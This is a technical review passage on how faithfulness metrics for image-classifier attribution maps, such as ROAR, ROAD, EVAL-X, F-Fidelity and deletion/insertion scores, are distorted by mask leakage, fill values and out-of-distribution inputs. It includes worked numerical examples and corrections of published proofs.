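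The mask information is therefore high. This would not distort the score if the mitigator were high too, so they also tested whether the mask can be recovered from the altered image. They set random pixels to the dataset's mean colour and trained a small network of three convolutional layers to predict whether each pixel was original or filled. Its error rate was almost zero, so with mean fill the mitigator is close to zero and nearly all the mask information enters the score.

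The ROAR results for the same method are what one would expect if the shape of the removed pixels reveals the class. With the top 10% of pixels replaced by the mean, the retrained network reached 74.9% accuracy. It still reached 73.7% with 70% replaced and 65.2% with 90% replaced. Redundancy between neighbouring pixels could also produce a flat curve, but it would not explain how a classifier gets almost 80% from the masks alone.

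### The step from bits to accuracy

The identity holds for any map and any fill. Applying it to a ROAR score also requires assuming that the classifier trained on the altered images makes nearly the best possible use of them.

Even for a perfect classifier, information doesn't fix accuracy exactly. For two equally likely classes, Rong and colleagues give the bounds

(I + 1)/2 ≤ accuracy ≤ H₂⁻¹(1 − I)

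where I is the mutual information in bits and H₂⁻¹ converts the entropy of a two-way choice back into the probability of the likelier answer. At 0 bits both bounds are 50%, and at 1 bit both are 100%, so the left-or-right example is safe. At half a bit they are 75% and 89%. The lower figure applies when half of the images settle the class completely and the other half leave a coin toss. The upper one applies when every image leaves the classifier 89% sure.

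A map that leaves more information can therefore still get lower accuracy. If map A leaves 0.5 bits spread evenly over the images and map B leaves 0.6 bits concentrated in 60% of them, the best classifier gets 89% accuracy with map A and 80% with map B. Rong and colleagues say that higher mutual information almost always leads to higher accuracy. This is reasonable when the difference in mutual information is large, but less so when it is small.

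Real classifiers also fall short of the best possible one. If the mask can be read off the altered image, an optimal classifier should do at least as well on that image as on the mask alone. For the averaged version of Integrated Gradients, the reported accuracy was almost 80% from the mask alone, but the network retrained on mean-filled images never exceeded 75.6%, whatever share of pixels was removed. The gap is a few points, so treating the network as optimal isn't a bad approximation here. The gap still suggests that how much leakage affects a ROAR score depends partly on how well the retrained network learns the shape of the mask.

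That new network is also a different model from the one the map was meant to explain. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, criticize all retraining tests for this, because a mismatch between map and score may come from the change of model rather than the map.

Mask shapes can affect ROAR even when they carry no class information. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compares two ways of deleting pixels at random from CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs in 200 species. One scatters the deleted pixels over the image, and the other deletes a single random rectangle of the same total area. Neither depends on the model or the bird. With half of the image deleted, the retrained network's accuracy was 71.0% after scattered deletion and 28.2% after rectangle deletion. With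 90% deleted, it was 62.0% and 5.3%.

This is presumably because a network can guess a missing pixel from its neighbours, but not a missing wing. In the identity, this is an effect on the feature information, with the mask information at zero. The effect favours blurry maps, whose highest values are clustered together. Song and colleagues tested this by smoothing the maps of standard methods before running ROAR. Smoothing uses neither the network nor the photograph, so it can't add information about what the network relied on. Yet a Gaussian blur improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets, though many of the differences were small.

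They also prove that a map that ignores the model can get the best possible ROAR score. In their example, two pixels are independent coin tosses and the label equals the first. A map that marks whichever pixel a given model relies on will sometimes mark the second, and removing that pixel leaves the label readable. A map that always marks the first pixel, whatever the model, brings accuracy down to chance and gets a perfect score. Because leakage makes good maps look bad and this effect makes uninformative maps look good, a surprising ROAR score in either direction has an explanation that doesn't involve faithfulness.

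### Explanations that encode the answer

The observation that a choice of features can reveal the label predates its use to criticize ROAR. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) studied methods that train two networks together. A selector takes the whole input and picks a few features, and a predictor has to name the class from those features. The training rewards correct predictions from few features, which seems like a good way to produce explanations.

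One of these methods, L2X, learned to classify MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel per image. A single pixel's value doesn't contain enough information for that. The selector had identified the digit from the whole image and encoded it in the position of the chosen pixel, and the predictor had learned the code. Jethani and colleagues prove that the training objective rewards this. If the input determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution under a penalty on the number of selected features never selects more than one. MNIST easily meets the second condition, with 784 pixels and ten classes.

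Jethani and colleagues built EVAL-X to detect this trick. It scores the selected features with a separate predictor, which is trained on features chosen by coin flips and so has no code to learn from the selection. On EVAL-X, the accuracy of L2X fell from 96.0% to 11.4% on images of ten digits, barely above guessing. On chest X-rays labelled for an enlarged heart, a task with two classes, it fell from 75.0% to 54.0%. They already remark that ROAR wouldn't catch the trick, because its retrained model can learn the code too.

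Their selectors were optimised to predict the label, but leakage does not require such training. Rong and colleagues found that masks from Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, which have no such objective, also leak class information.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) defined this idea formally in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*. Let v be a set of features, a the values they take in some input, and E_v an indicator that is 1 when the method selects exactly v. The explanation is encoding if, for some selections and values that occur, the label still depends on E_v given that the features in v have the values a. In other words, the choice of features gives information about the label beyond what their values give. Their simplest example is distinguishing pneumonia from the common cold. A method that selects the patient's height when pneumonia is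 likely and hair colour otherwise allows a near-perfect diagnosis, although both features are irrelevant.

By this definition, the perfect map in the left-or-right example is not at fault. It selects the object, whose position already gives the class, so the method's choice of pixels adds no class information. The mask reveals the class only because the object does. The problem comes from ROAR, which removes the object but keeps its outline.

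ROAR can also score an explanation too highly. Puli and colleagues consider three fair coins a, b and c. If c = 1, the label equals a with probability 0.9, and if c = 0, it equals b with probability 0.9. An explanation marks a when c = 1 and b when c = 0, and never marks c. Someone who sees only the value of a would predict the label correctly 70% of the time, since a is relevant in just half the cases. Someone who also knows that the method chose a can infer that c = 1 and is right 90% of the time, so the explanation encodes c. ROAR removes the marked coin, and the other two carry no information about the label, so accuracy falls to 50% and the explanation gets the best possible score. Marking c as well would not improve it. A reader of the explanation would conclude that c doesn't matter, although c determines which of the other two coins predicts the label.

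Puli and colleagues prove that the highest-scoring explanation under EVAL-X is never an encoding one, provided that the method may select any number of features. If it may select only one, the proof no longer applies, and in the example with three coins the encoding explanation scores higher than one that always selects c. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) had already shown that EVAL-X can miss encoding on movie reviews. It selected words by how strongly each one correlates with the predicted label, using no other information from the model, and for selections of 10 to 100 tokens the scores didn't drop enough for EVAL-X to flag them. Puli and colleagues propose another score, STRIPE-X, and prove that it always ranks non-encoding explanations above encoding ones. They used it to find encoding in explanations that a language model wrote for the sentiment of movie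 reviews.

### Mask shapes without retraining

Rong and colleagues conclude that leakage fundamentally affects many earlier evaluations that used a fixed fill value, including the deletion and insertion scores of *RISE*. Later papers repeat this conclusion. For example, *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) cites them for the claim that standard insertion and deletion tests leak information through the pattern of removed pixels.

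The derivation doesn't quite support this, because deletion and insertion use the original network, which never trained on masked images and so could not have learned from them that a hole on the left means "left". The network can respond to the shape of a hole only if that shape resembles something it learned from ordinary photographs.

The shape of the removed pixels sometimes carries class information. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs it had classified correctly. They covered the labelled object along its exact outline with grey or black, so that a pair of sunglasses left a sunglasses-shaped hole. For comparison, they cut each mask into four quarters and moved each quarter to the opposite corner of the picture, which kept the covered area the same but destroyed the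 outline.

Moving the quarters also uncovers parts of the object, which should raise accuracy by itself. To separate this from the effect of shape, they also ran both tests with their own method, layer masking, which applies the mask inside every layer of the network and pads the edges from neighbouring values, so that the network processes only the visible part of the image. Of the three masking methods, layer masking had the lowest average accuracy when the object-shaped mask was in place and the highest when the mask was broken. They infer that the outline gave the network some help when the masked area was filled with grey or black.

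The effect varies greatly between classes. For sunglasses and obelisks, an object-shaped hole filled with grey or black reduced accuracy much less than layer masking did. Colour may partly explain this, since sunglasses are often black and obelisks grey. In other classes the hole caused errors, and with black fill the network often classified a prairie grouse as a black grouse.

In their other experiment, they covered ImageNet photographs with grey in square patches of 16 × 16 pixels, either in random order or starting with the most important patches according to a set of published saliency maps. The area under the accuracy curve was 0.240 for the random order and 0.374 for the saliency order. Lower is better in MoRF order, so the random order scored better than the saliency maps. Balasubramanian and Feizi attribute this to shape, because scattered grey squares look like a maze or a crossword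 puzzle, which are both ImageNet classes, while the important patches form one connected area. When they removed irregular segments that follow the contents of the picture, the saliency order scored better, at 0.137 against 0.463 for one kind of segment. The saliency order also scored better on square patches with layer masking, at 0.484 against 0.577.

Training on grey patches is the obvious remedy, and many image classifiers get some of it from standard data augmentation, which pastes grey areas into training images. Balasubramanian and Feizi repeated the outline test on a ResNet-50 trained this way. Its average accuracy under grey and black fill rose to match its accuracy under layer masking. For sunglasses and megaliths, however, filling the object's shape with grey or black still reduced accuracy less than layer masking did, so the network was apparently still using the outline.

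## Remove and Debias, a repair for the leakage, and its retest on other networks

Training a network on grey patches only partly removes its response to the shape of a hole. Rong and colleagues tried to hide the hole instead, by estimating each removed pixel from its neighbours and adding a little noise. A classifier then can't easily tell which pixels are original, so it can't infer the class from the mask. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, this fill also made retraining unnecessary. They call the test that uses this fill without retraining ROAD (Remove and Debias).

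### How the fill works

The leakage in a ROAR score is the mask information minus the mitigator, and this difference has a second form:

I(C;M) − I(C;M|x′) = I(x′;M) − I(x′;M|C)

The last term can't be negative, so the leakage is never larger than I(x′;M), the information that the altered image gives about the mask. A fill that hides the mask therefore limits the leakage for any attribution map. Rong and colleagues note that I(x′;M) usually can't reach zero, because the altered image and the mask both depend on the class and so share information about it.

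Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar. On CIFAR-10, a pixel's correlation is 0.89 with the pixels directly above, below and beside it, and 0.82 with its diagonal neighbours. The new fill, which Rong and colleagues call noisy linear imputation, uses this similarity in three steps:

1. For each removed pixel, write an equation that sets it equal to a weighted mean of its eight neighbours. Each direct neighbour has a weight of 1/6 and each diagonal neighbour 1/12, so the weights add up to 1.
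2. Put in the values of the pixels that are still there, and solve all the equations together.
3. Add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each solution.

For example, suppose a removed pixel's direct neighbours have brightness values of 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6, and its diagonal neighbours have values of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. Each group adds up to 3.0, so the estimate is 3.0/6 + 3.0/12 = 0.75. The noise then raises or lowers it slightly.

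When removed pixels touch, their equations have to be solved together because each pixel appears in the other's equation. If two adjacent pixels p and q are both missing, and their known neighbours contribute 0.60 to p and 0.20 to q, then p = 0.60 + q/6 and q = 0.20 + p/6, which gives p ≈ 0.65 and q ≈ 0.31. With half of a CIFAR-10 image missing, there are 512 equations per colour channel, but each contains at most nine unknowns, so a computer solves them quickly.

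Without the noise, every filled pixel would exactly equal the weighted mean of its neighbours, and a network could learn to detect this. To check whether the new fill hides the mask, Rong and colleagues again trained their small network to predict which pixels were filled. It made far more errors than with mean fill, where it had made almost none.

### Four versions of Integrated Gradients

The table shows how ROAR and its LeRF counterpart ranked plain Integrated Gradients and its three SmoothGrad forms, with retraining and up to half of the pixels removed.

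| Method | MoRF, mean fill | LeRF, mean fill | MoRF, new fill | LeRF, new fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Averaged | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Variance | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With mean fill, the ranks from the two orders differ by 1, 3, 0 and 2 places. The squares of these differences add up to 14, so the Spearman correlation is 1 − 6 × 14 / (4 × 15) = −0.4. With the new fill, both orders give the same ranking, so the correlation is 1.

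The averaged version ranked last in MoRF order and first in LeRF order, as expected of a map with a leaky mask. Its masks alone had been enough to classify almost 80% of the images. With half of the pixels removed, the new fill lowered its MoRF accuracy from 75.0% to 67.5%, which moved it from last place to first. Its LeRF accuracy stayed at 81.3%.

### All eight methods, with and without retraining

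Rong and colleagues also ranked all eight attribution methods at each share of removed pixels and correlated the MoRF ranks with the LeRF ranks. The new fill raised the correlation from −0.01 to 0.61 with retraining and from 0.01 to 0.58 without it.

It also brought the rankings with and without retraining closer together, raising their correlation from 0.15 to 0.84 in MoRF order and from 0.09 to 0.94 in LeRF order. Rong and colleagues conclude that one can skip the retraining. Scoring one attribution method on CIFAR-10 then takes 33 seconds, less than 1% of the 3,903 seconds that ROAR needs.

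They suggest that leakage may cause a major share of the inconsistency between the two orders. This is doubtful as a general explanation, because with mean fill the two orders disagree as much without retraining (0.01) as with it (−0.01), and without retraining no classifier can learn the masks.

The appendix makes it possible to see where the agreement comes from, because it also correlates rankings that use different fills.

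| Where the new fill replaces mean fill | With retraining | Without retraining |
|---|---|---|
| In neither order | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| In MoRF order only | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| In LeRF order only | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| In both orders | 0.61 | 0.58 |

With retraining, most of the gain comes from changing the fill in MoRF order. This fits the leakage explanation, since leakage makes good maps look bad in that order. Without retraining, agreement is highest with mean fill in MoRF order and the new fill in LeRF order, a combination nobody proposed.

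The LeRF ranking with mean fill and no retraining is the outlier. Its correlation with the five other LeRF rankings in the appendix is at most 0.10, while those five correlate with one another at 0.79 to 0.96. Tomsett and colleagues' edge detector got one of its high LeRF scores in the same setting.

The accuracies suggest that out-of-distribution images are the cause. For the averaged version of Integrated Gradients, replacing the least relevant half of the pixels with the mean colour lowers the original network's accuracy from 84.5% to 57.6%. A retrained network still reaches 81.3% on such images, so the remaining pixels contain most of the information a classifier needs. The original network presumably does worse because it has never seen photographs full of mean-coloured dots. With the new fill, the original network reaches 81.0%. The LeRF score with mean fill therefore depends heavily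 on how well the network handles a particular pattern of dots, which differs between maps.

So the new fill seems to repair two faults, leakage when there is retraining and out-of-distribution images when there is none.

### A better disguise and a second dataset

If hiding the mask makes the two orders agree, a fill that hides it better should produce more agreement. Rong and colleagues tested this with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is trained to fill gaps so that a second network can't detect the filled pixels. Their mask-predicting network performed worst on this fill. They also repeated all the experiments with a ResNet-50 on Food-101, a collection of photographs of 101 kinds of food. The table gives the correlation between the MoRF and LeRF rankings in each case.

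| Fill | Retraining | CIFAR-10 | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed colour | yes | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| Neighbours plus noise | yes | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| GAN | yes | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Fixed colour | no | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| Neighbours plus noise (ROAD) | no | 0.58 | −0.03 |
| GAN | no | −0.07 | −0.44 |

On CIFAR-10, the GAN hid the mask best but produced much less agreement than the simpler fill. Rong and colleagues point out that the GAN can add things that were not in the photograph, such as new patterns on a dog's body, and that it works badly when most of the picture is missing.

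A fill may also guess the removed pixels too well. A perfect guess would restore the photograph, and every attribution map would get the same score. As the fill approaches that point, the differences between methods may shrink until small errors decide the ranking. When the half of the pixels that the averaged version of Integrated Gradients ranks as most relevant is removed, the original network classifies 14.7% of the images correctly with mean fill, 45.6% with the neighbour fill and 66.6% with the GAN fill. Duan and colleagues make a related objection to ROAD, that it replaces pixels with substantial values and doesn't fully drop them.

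The Food-101 results are worse for ROAD. Without retraining, as in ROAD, the new fill lowered the correlation from 0.32 to −0.03. Rong and colleagues call this a slight decrease and explain that the curves on Food-101 are often so close together that small differences change the ranking. They may be right, but then ROAD can't reliably rank these eight methods on this dataset.

The claim that ROAD can replace retraining had better support on Food-101. With the new fill, the rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.81 in both orders, compared with 0.12 in MoRF order and 0.02 in LeRF order with a fixed colour. ROAD therefore seems to be a fair substitute for retraining with the same fill on both datasets, while the agreement between MoRF and LeRF appeared on only one of them.

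### Blurred maps still score better

Song and colleagues found that ROAD, like ROAR, tends to give smoothed maps better scores, although smoothing adds no information about the network. They repeated their smoothing experiment with ROAD on CIFAR-10, CUB-200 and SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. They smoothed each map with a Gaussian blur or with max-pooling, which gives each position the largest value in its neighbourhood.

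This is unsurprising, because the neighbour fill restores scattered pixels fairly well but fills the middle of a large hole, where no known neighbours are left, with only a smooth blend of colours from the edge. A compact map therefore does more damage than a scattered one that removes the same number of pixels.

In MoRF order, where more damage means a better score, this favours compact maps. In LeRF order it should favour scattered maps, for the same reason as in the example of the ship and the sky. ROAD may therefore itself create a conflict between the two orders when it compares methods whose maps differ in how scattered they are. The eight methods Rong and colleagues tested were all variants of Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, which both assign values pixel by pixel, so their experiments were not a severe test of this.

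### The retest on other networks

Duan and colleagues ran a broader comparison, called Meta-Rank, of eight attribution methods on 13 pairs of network and dataset. They used six convolutional networks and four datasets: ImageNet, Food-101, Places-365 (photographs of scenes) and NWPU-RESISC45 (satellite and aerial images in 45 classes). Scoring each pair in both removal orders made 26 test cases. The methods were gradient saliency, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM (which combines Guided Backpropagation with Grad-CAM), and three others that pass information backwards through the network: LRP, DeepLift and Deconvolution. DeepLift explains the difference between the output for the image and the output for a reference input.

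A Spearman correlation above 0.8 counts as strong here, one from 0.6 to 0.8 as moderate, and one below 0.6 as weak. With ordinary removal, none of the nine comparisons between MoRF and LeRF was strong. Changing the network while keeping the dataset and the removal order gave a strong correlation in 2 of 18 comparisons, and changing the dataset gave one in 5 of 18. Rankings stayed nearly the same when the network came from different stages of one training run. For example, a ResNet-18 on the satellite images gave almost the same ranking after 100, 150 and 200 rounds of training. So random fluctuation between training checkpoints doesn't explain the differences between settings.

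Duan and colleagues then used ROAD with both removal orders on a ResNet-18 for the satellite images and an Inception-v4 for Food-101, which gave four rankings. None of the six pairwise correlations between these rankings was strong. They conclude that ROAD does no better than simple baselines on more varied networks and datasets.

This conclusion is stronger than the test supports, for two reasons. ROAD's own correlations on CIFAR-10 were 0.61 and 0.58, which would count as moderate and weak on this scale, so even if ROAD worked exactly as well on the new networks, there would probably be no strong correlation. The threshold is also strict with eight methods. The Spearman formula becomes 1 − Σδ²/84, so moving one method four places while the others keep their order lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.76.

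The other reason is that only two of the six correlations compare MoRF with LeRF on the same network. The remaining four compare a ResNet-18 on satellite images with an Inception-v4 on food. Rong and colleagues had not claimed that ROAD would make such rankings agree. An attribution method may be faithful on one network and unfaithful on another, and a good metric would then rank it differently on each. Hesse et al. (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, evaluated 23 attribution methods with a protocol that allows comparisons between models. They found that changes in a network's design changed the quality of its attributions in consistent ways.

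Duan and colleagues show the ROAD correlations as coloured bands without values, but a result in their supplement limits how high one of the two relevant correlations can be. On Inception-v4, ROAD ranked LRP best of the eight methods in MoRF order and worst in LeRF order. LRP therefore adds 7² = 49 to the sum of squared rank differences. The other seven methods must move by at least one place on average, which adds at least 7. The correlation is therefore at most 1 − 56/84 = 0.33, even if the other methods kept the same relative order.

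That is a failure, and it is consistent with the −0.03 that Rong and colleagues got on Food-101 with a ResNet-50. The evidence from the satellite images is less clear. The supplement describes ROAD's results in the two orders as generally consistent but different in detail, which is milder than the main paper's conclusion. Together, the experiments show that ROAD's agreement between removal orders does not carry over to Food-101, but they don't show how often it would carry over elsewhere.

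The supplement also objects that accuracy under ROAD fell faster in LeRF order than in MoRF order for Integrated Gradients, gradient times input and DeepLift, which it says contradicts the facts. But a metric has to be able to give this result, since a map can be worse than a random one. Rong and colleagues' own experiments gave the same result for the averaged version of Guided Backpropagation, where removing 10% of the pixels under ROAD left 74.6% accuracy in MoRF order and 71.8% in LeRF order. The three methods in the objection can also give negative values, which Tomsett and colleagues suspected of worsening LeRF scores.

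Duan and colleagues measured ROAD's running time in hours on their datasets, and it rose steeply with the share of removed pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, while a 224 × 224 image has about 50,000, so the system of equations is much larger. ROAR would also be slower on these datasets, so the claim that ROAD is much faster than ROAR may still hold. But ROAD's 33 seconds on CIFAR-10 are a poor guide to its running time on larger photographs.

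### Combining the rankings instead of repairing the metric

Duan and colleagues propose to accept that the settings disagree and to combine their rankings into one. For each pair of methods A and B, they take the share P of the 26 test cases in which A ranks above B. They then look for a score κ for each method such that

κ(A) − κ(B) = log(P / (1 − P))

If A ranks above B in 20 of the 26 cases, for instance, its score should be log(20/6) = 1.20 higher. Gradient times input scored highest at 2.32, followed by Integrated Gradients at 2.07 and DeepLift at 1.08. The other five methods had negative scores, and Deconvolution was last at −3.97. The 0.25 difference between the top two corresponds to gradient times input ranking higher in about 56% of the cases, which is close to a tie.

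Such a score helps someone choose a default method for an unfamiliar network. It doesn't resolve the conflict, because two methods that each win half of the cases get equal scores even if one wins every MoRF case and the other every LeRF case.

Duan and colleagues hope that a wider range of test cases will also neutralise the bias from removing pixels. This works only if the bias favours different methods in different cases. The three methods with positive scores all estimate how the output changes between the image and a reference input, which is usually all zeros. If the removal sets pixels to zero, as is common, it produces the change that these methods estimate in every one of the 26 cases, and adding more cases with the same fill would not remove that advantage.

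### Fine-tuning on random masks, and planted triggers

Another repair, *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2025), still adapts the network to missing features but doesn't use the attribution maps in training. It fine-tunes the model on inputs with randomly masked features, so the shape of the mask is unrelated to the class and the model can't learn to infer the class from it. When scoring a map, it also masks at random within the features the map marks, which keeps the altered inputs similar to those used in fine-tuning.

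EVAL-X uses random selections for the same purpose, but it trains a separate predictor, whereas F-Fidelity fine-tunes the model under study. Some of the objection to ROAR still applies, since the fine-tuned model is not quite the one that the maps explain. To test F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues deliberately degraded the maps from existing attribution methods to create a known order from better to worse. F-Fidelity recovered this order better than earlier metrics. Recovering a known order is stronger evidence for a metric than agreement between MoRF and LeRF.

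The backdoor benchmark BackX, from Yang and colleagues, is another way to test attribution maps against a known answer. It uses networks with a planted backdoor, which are trained to give a chosen class whenever a small pattern, the trigger, appears in the picture. When the trigger changes the answer, a faithful map should mark the trigger. This gets around the lack of true attribution maps that Tomsett and colleagues described. But a trigger is a small, self-contained cue with a very strong effect, so a method that finds it may still do badly on ordinary photographs, where the evidence is spread over several parts that can replace one another.

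Some recent work combines several kinds of test. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* presents a version of Integrated Gradients that introduces an image's broad structure before its fine detail. The paper proves that its path from the reference input to the image is mathematically optimal, but it states that this doesn't make the attributions faithful and treats their faithfulness as an empirical question. It evaluates the method with removal tests, retraining, a test designed with leakage in mind, and a check of whether the maps locate the right region, which requires no removal.

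## Deletion, insertion and the choice of fill value on ImageNet

Novello and colleagues recommended deletion over insertion because deletion starts from a real photograph, while insertion starts from a black picture. That advice is less useful if the deletion ranking depends on what replaces the deleted pixels. In *Back to the Baseline* (dated June 2024, posted December 2025), Picard, Boissin and colleagues tested this on ImageNet and found that the deletion ranking changes a great deal with the fill value, while the insertion ranking changes little.

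### Eleven fills on one network

They took a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, more than 15 attribution methods and more than 2,000 validation photographs, and computed the deletion score with one fill after another. Their eleven fills were:

- noise, either uniform or Gaussian
- a single colour, which was zero, the dataset's mean, the dataset's median or a random colour
- material from the photograph itself, which was its average colour, its pixels shuffled across the whole picture, or its pixels shuffled locally
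- a version of the photograph with either the strengths or the positions of its component waves scrambled (its Fourier magnitude or phase)

The ranking of methods under deletion varied widely between fills. The insertion ranking, computed with the same eleven fills on 14,000 explanations, was much steadier. Another test used nine fills and 6,000 explanations on a Vision Transformer (ViT), a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The deletion ranking was as unstable there as on the ResNet50, and the insertion ranking was slightly unstable too. The paper plots these rankings but gives no rank correlation, so it is hard to say how much steadier insertion is.

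Picard and colleagues point out that anyone who wants a particular method to win on deletion can look for a fill that favours it.

### Two pixels and two fills

A linear model with two pixels can show why the fill value matters. Let f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂, with input (0.2, 1) and output 1.6. Pixel values are standardised so that 0 is the dataset average and black is −1.

In a linear model, replacing pixel i with the fill value r lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − r), where xᵢ is the pixel's value and wᵢ is its weight. The best deletion order therefore sorts the pixels by this drop, largest first. Suppose two pixels have weights 3 and 1 and values 0.2 and 1. With mean fill (r = 0), the drops are 0.6 and 1.0, so the second pixel should be deleted first. With black fill (r = −1), they are 3.6 and 2.0, so the first pixel should be deleted first.

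Gradient times input gives the pixels 0.6 and 1.0, which is the right order for mean fill. Gradient saliency gives them 3 and 1, which is the right order for black. These are the deletion curves:

| Fill | Gradient times input | Gradient saliency | Better map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean colour (0) | 1.6, 0.6, 0 | 1.6, 1.0, 0 | gradient times input |
| Black (−1) | 1.6, −0.4, −4.0 | 1.6, −2.0, −4.0 | gradient saliency |

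Both maps describe the model correctly. The first pixel has the larger weight but is already close to average, so setting it to the average changes the output little, while setting it to black changes it a lot. In this example the two orders tie at a fill value of r = −0.2. Darker fills favour gradient saliency, and lighter fills favour gradient times input.

Gradient times input also depends on the scale on which the pixels are stored. If the same picture is stored on a scale where black is 0, the input becomes (1.2, 2) and the model becomes 3p₁ + p₂ − 4, which gives every picture the same output as before. But gradient times input is now 3.6 and 2.0, so it ranks the first pixel first and scores best under black fill. On a linear model, gradient times input is the best map when the fill colour is the one stored as 0. For the same reason, "zero fill" in a paper is ambiguous, since it may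 mean black, mid-grey or the average colour.

### The two propositions

Picard and colleagues state that, for linear models, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, RISE and occlusion (covering one feature at a time) all get the lowest possible deletion score when the fill value is zero.

The proof works out each map. For an output Σ wⱼxⱼ + b, gradient times input and occlusion both give pixel i the value wᵢxᵢ, and Integrated Gradients from a zero reference is proportional to it. RISE gives

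b + ½(Σ wⱼxⱼ + wᵢxᵢ)

which halves wᵢxᵢ and adds the same constant for every pixel, so the order is the same. The printed sum gives the first removed pixel the largest factor, although that pixel's contribution is gone from every later step. With the factors the right way round, the conclusion holds.

According to the second proposition, gradient saliency and SmoothGrad, which are identical on a linear model, get the lowest possible deletion score when the fill adds random noise, uniform between 0 and 1, to the pixel's value.

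As printed, this is backwards. The noise averages +0.5, so adding it to a pixel with a positive weight raises the output. In the two-pixel model, the average deletion curve is 1.6, 3.1, 3.6 if the first pixel is deleted first, which is the order gradient saliency gives, and 1.6, 2.1, 3.6 if the second is. Lower is better, so gradient saliency gets the worst possible score. The mistake is in the last step of the proof in the appendix, which uses the rearrangement inequality. By that theorem, the sum of products is smallest when the largest factors are paired with the smallest weights, but the proof pairs them with the largest.

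Subtracting the noise would make the proposition true, because the curves would then be 1.6, 0.1, −0.4 and 1.6, 1.1, −0.4. Noise with an average of zero wouldn't change the average output, so every order would tie. The proposition also needs the signed gradient, which the paper uses to define saliency. The more common version ignores the sign and would put a pixel with a large negative weight near the front of the order instead of at the end, where it belongs.

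The error matters less than it might seem, because the fills in the ResNet50 experiment don't add noise to the pixels. The uniform fill replaces each pixel with noise. On a linear model, this has the same average effect as a constant fill of 0.5, and in the two-pixel example it favours the order from gradient times input. The results with the black fill show that the best method can change with the fill, and this doesn't depend on the second proposition.

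### Why the insertion ranking changes less

On a linear model, insertion can't be steadier than deletion when the fill changes. For any one fill, the two scores add up to the same total for every map, as they do for all additive models, so they rank the maps identically. Picard and colleagues therefore looked for another explanation for the ResNet50 in how unusual the images are at each stage of a run.

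They measured this with a 1-nearest-neighbour score. It uses the network's activations in a late layer, h(x), which summarise how the network represents the image x. The score is the distance from these activations to those of the closest training image:

s(x) = min ‖h(x) − h(t)‖, over all training images t

The score is low when the network represents an altered photograph much as it represents some real photograph, and high when the representation is unlike that of any training image. The score is a distance and has no natural cut-off, so the useful result is the comparison between insertion and deletion.

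On average, 80% of the area under the insertion curve came from steps where the image was strongly out-of-distribution. For deletion, 80% came from a small number of early steps, where the image was still close to normal.

The shapes of the curves probably explain much of this. Suppose a run has eleven states, from an untouched photograph to pure fill, and the output under deletion is 1.0, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and then 0. The first three states contribute 1.7 of the total 2.0, or 85%. An insertion curve that goes 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 passes 80% of its total only at the tenth state, so its area is spread over nearly the whole run, and for most of the run a large part of the image is fill.

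They conclude that the insertion score depends mainly on how the network handles images unlike those it was trained on. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of the fill value, and a map scores well if the first few pixels it adds are enough to make the image resemble the training images. If insertion mainly rewards this, the same maps may score best whatever the fill value, which would make the ranking stable for a reason that has little to do with faithfulness.

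This is plausible, but the 80% shares are weak evidence for it because a step can contribute a large share of the area without separating the methods. In the deletion example above, the first state, the untouched photograph, accounts for half of the total and is the same for every map. A direct test would compare the methods using only the steps with low out-of-distribution scores and check whether the insertion ranking then depends on the fill.

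In *EvalAttAI*, Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) had also blamed strange inputs for a conflict between deletion and insertion. They scored six attribution methods on CIFAR-10 with three networks: a ResNet18, the same design trained on noisy images, and a Bayesian network, which represents its weights as probability distributions. Both scores measured accuracy, used the mean colour as fill and stopped after 45% of the pixels, so a difference in fill can't explain why they disagreed. The published rankings give Spearman correlations between deletion and insertion of −0.83, −0.89 and −0.71, so the two orders are nearly reversed on all three networks.

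Grad-CAM ranked first on insertion for all three networks, but last or next to last on deletion. It was the only method that beat a random map on insertion. It isn't clear why. Compact maps may score well on insertion because they quickly restore something recognisable, but Nielsen and colleagues computed Grad-CAM at the first convolutional layer, where its maps are much finer than usual. Training on noise didn't reduce the conflict between the two metrics, though that is not the same as training on images with mean-coloured holes.

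The EvalAttAI metric doesn't replace pixels, so it needs no fill value. It repeatedly adds one tenth of the attribution map to the image and records how fast accuracy falls. On a linear model, adding a tenth of the map a changes the output by 0.1 · Σ wᵢaᵢ, and among maps of equal length the gradient changes it the most. EvalAttAI is therefore likely to favour the plain gradient, much as zero fill favours gradient times input. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad did take the top two places on all three networks, and the paper recommends the plain gradient as the standard method.

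### Removing information without making strange images

Picard and colleagues say a fill should remove the information in the pixels it replaces while keeping the image in-distribution. They measure removal by how far the logits fall, averaged over the dataset, as the fill replaces more of the image. They use the 1-nearest-neighbour score to measure how far out-of-distribution the filled image is.

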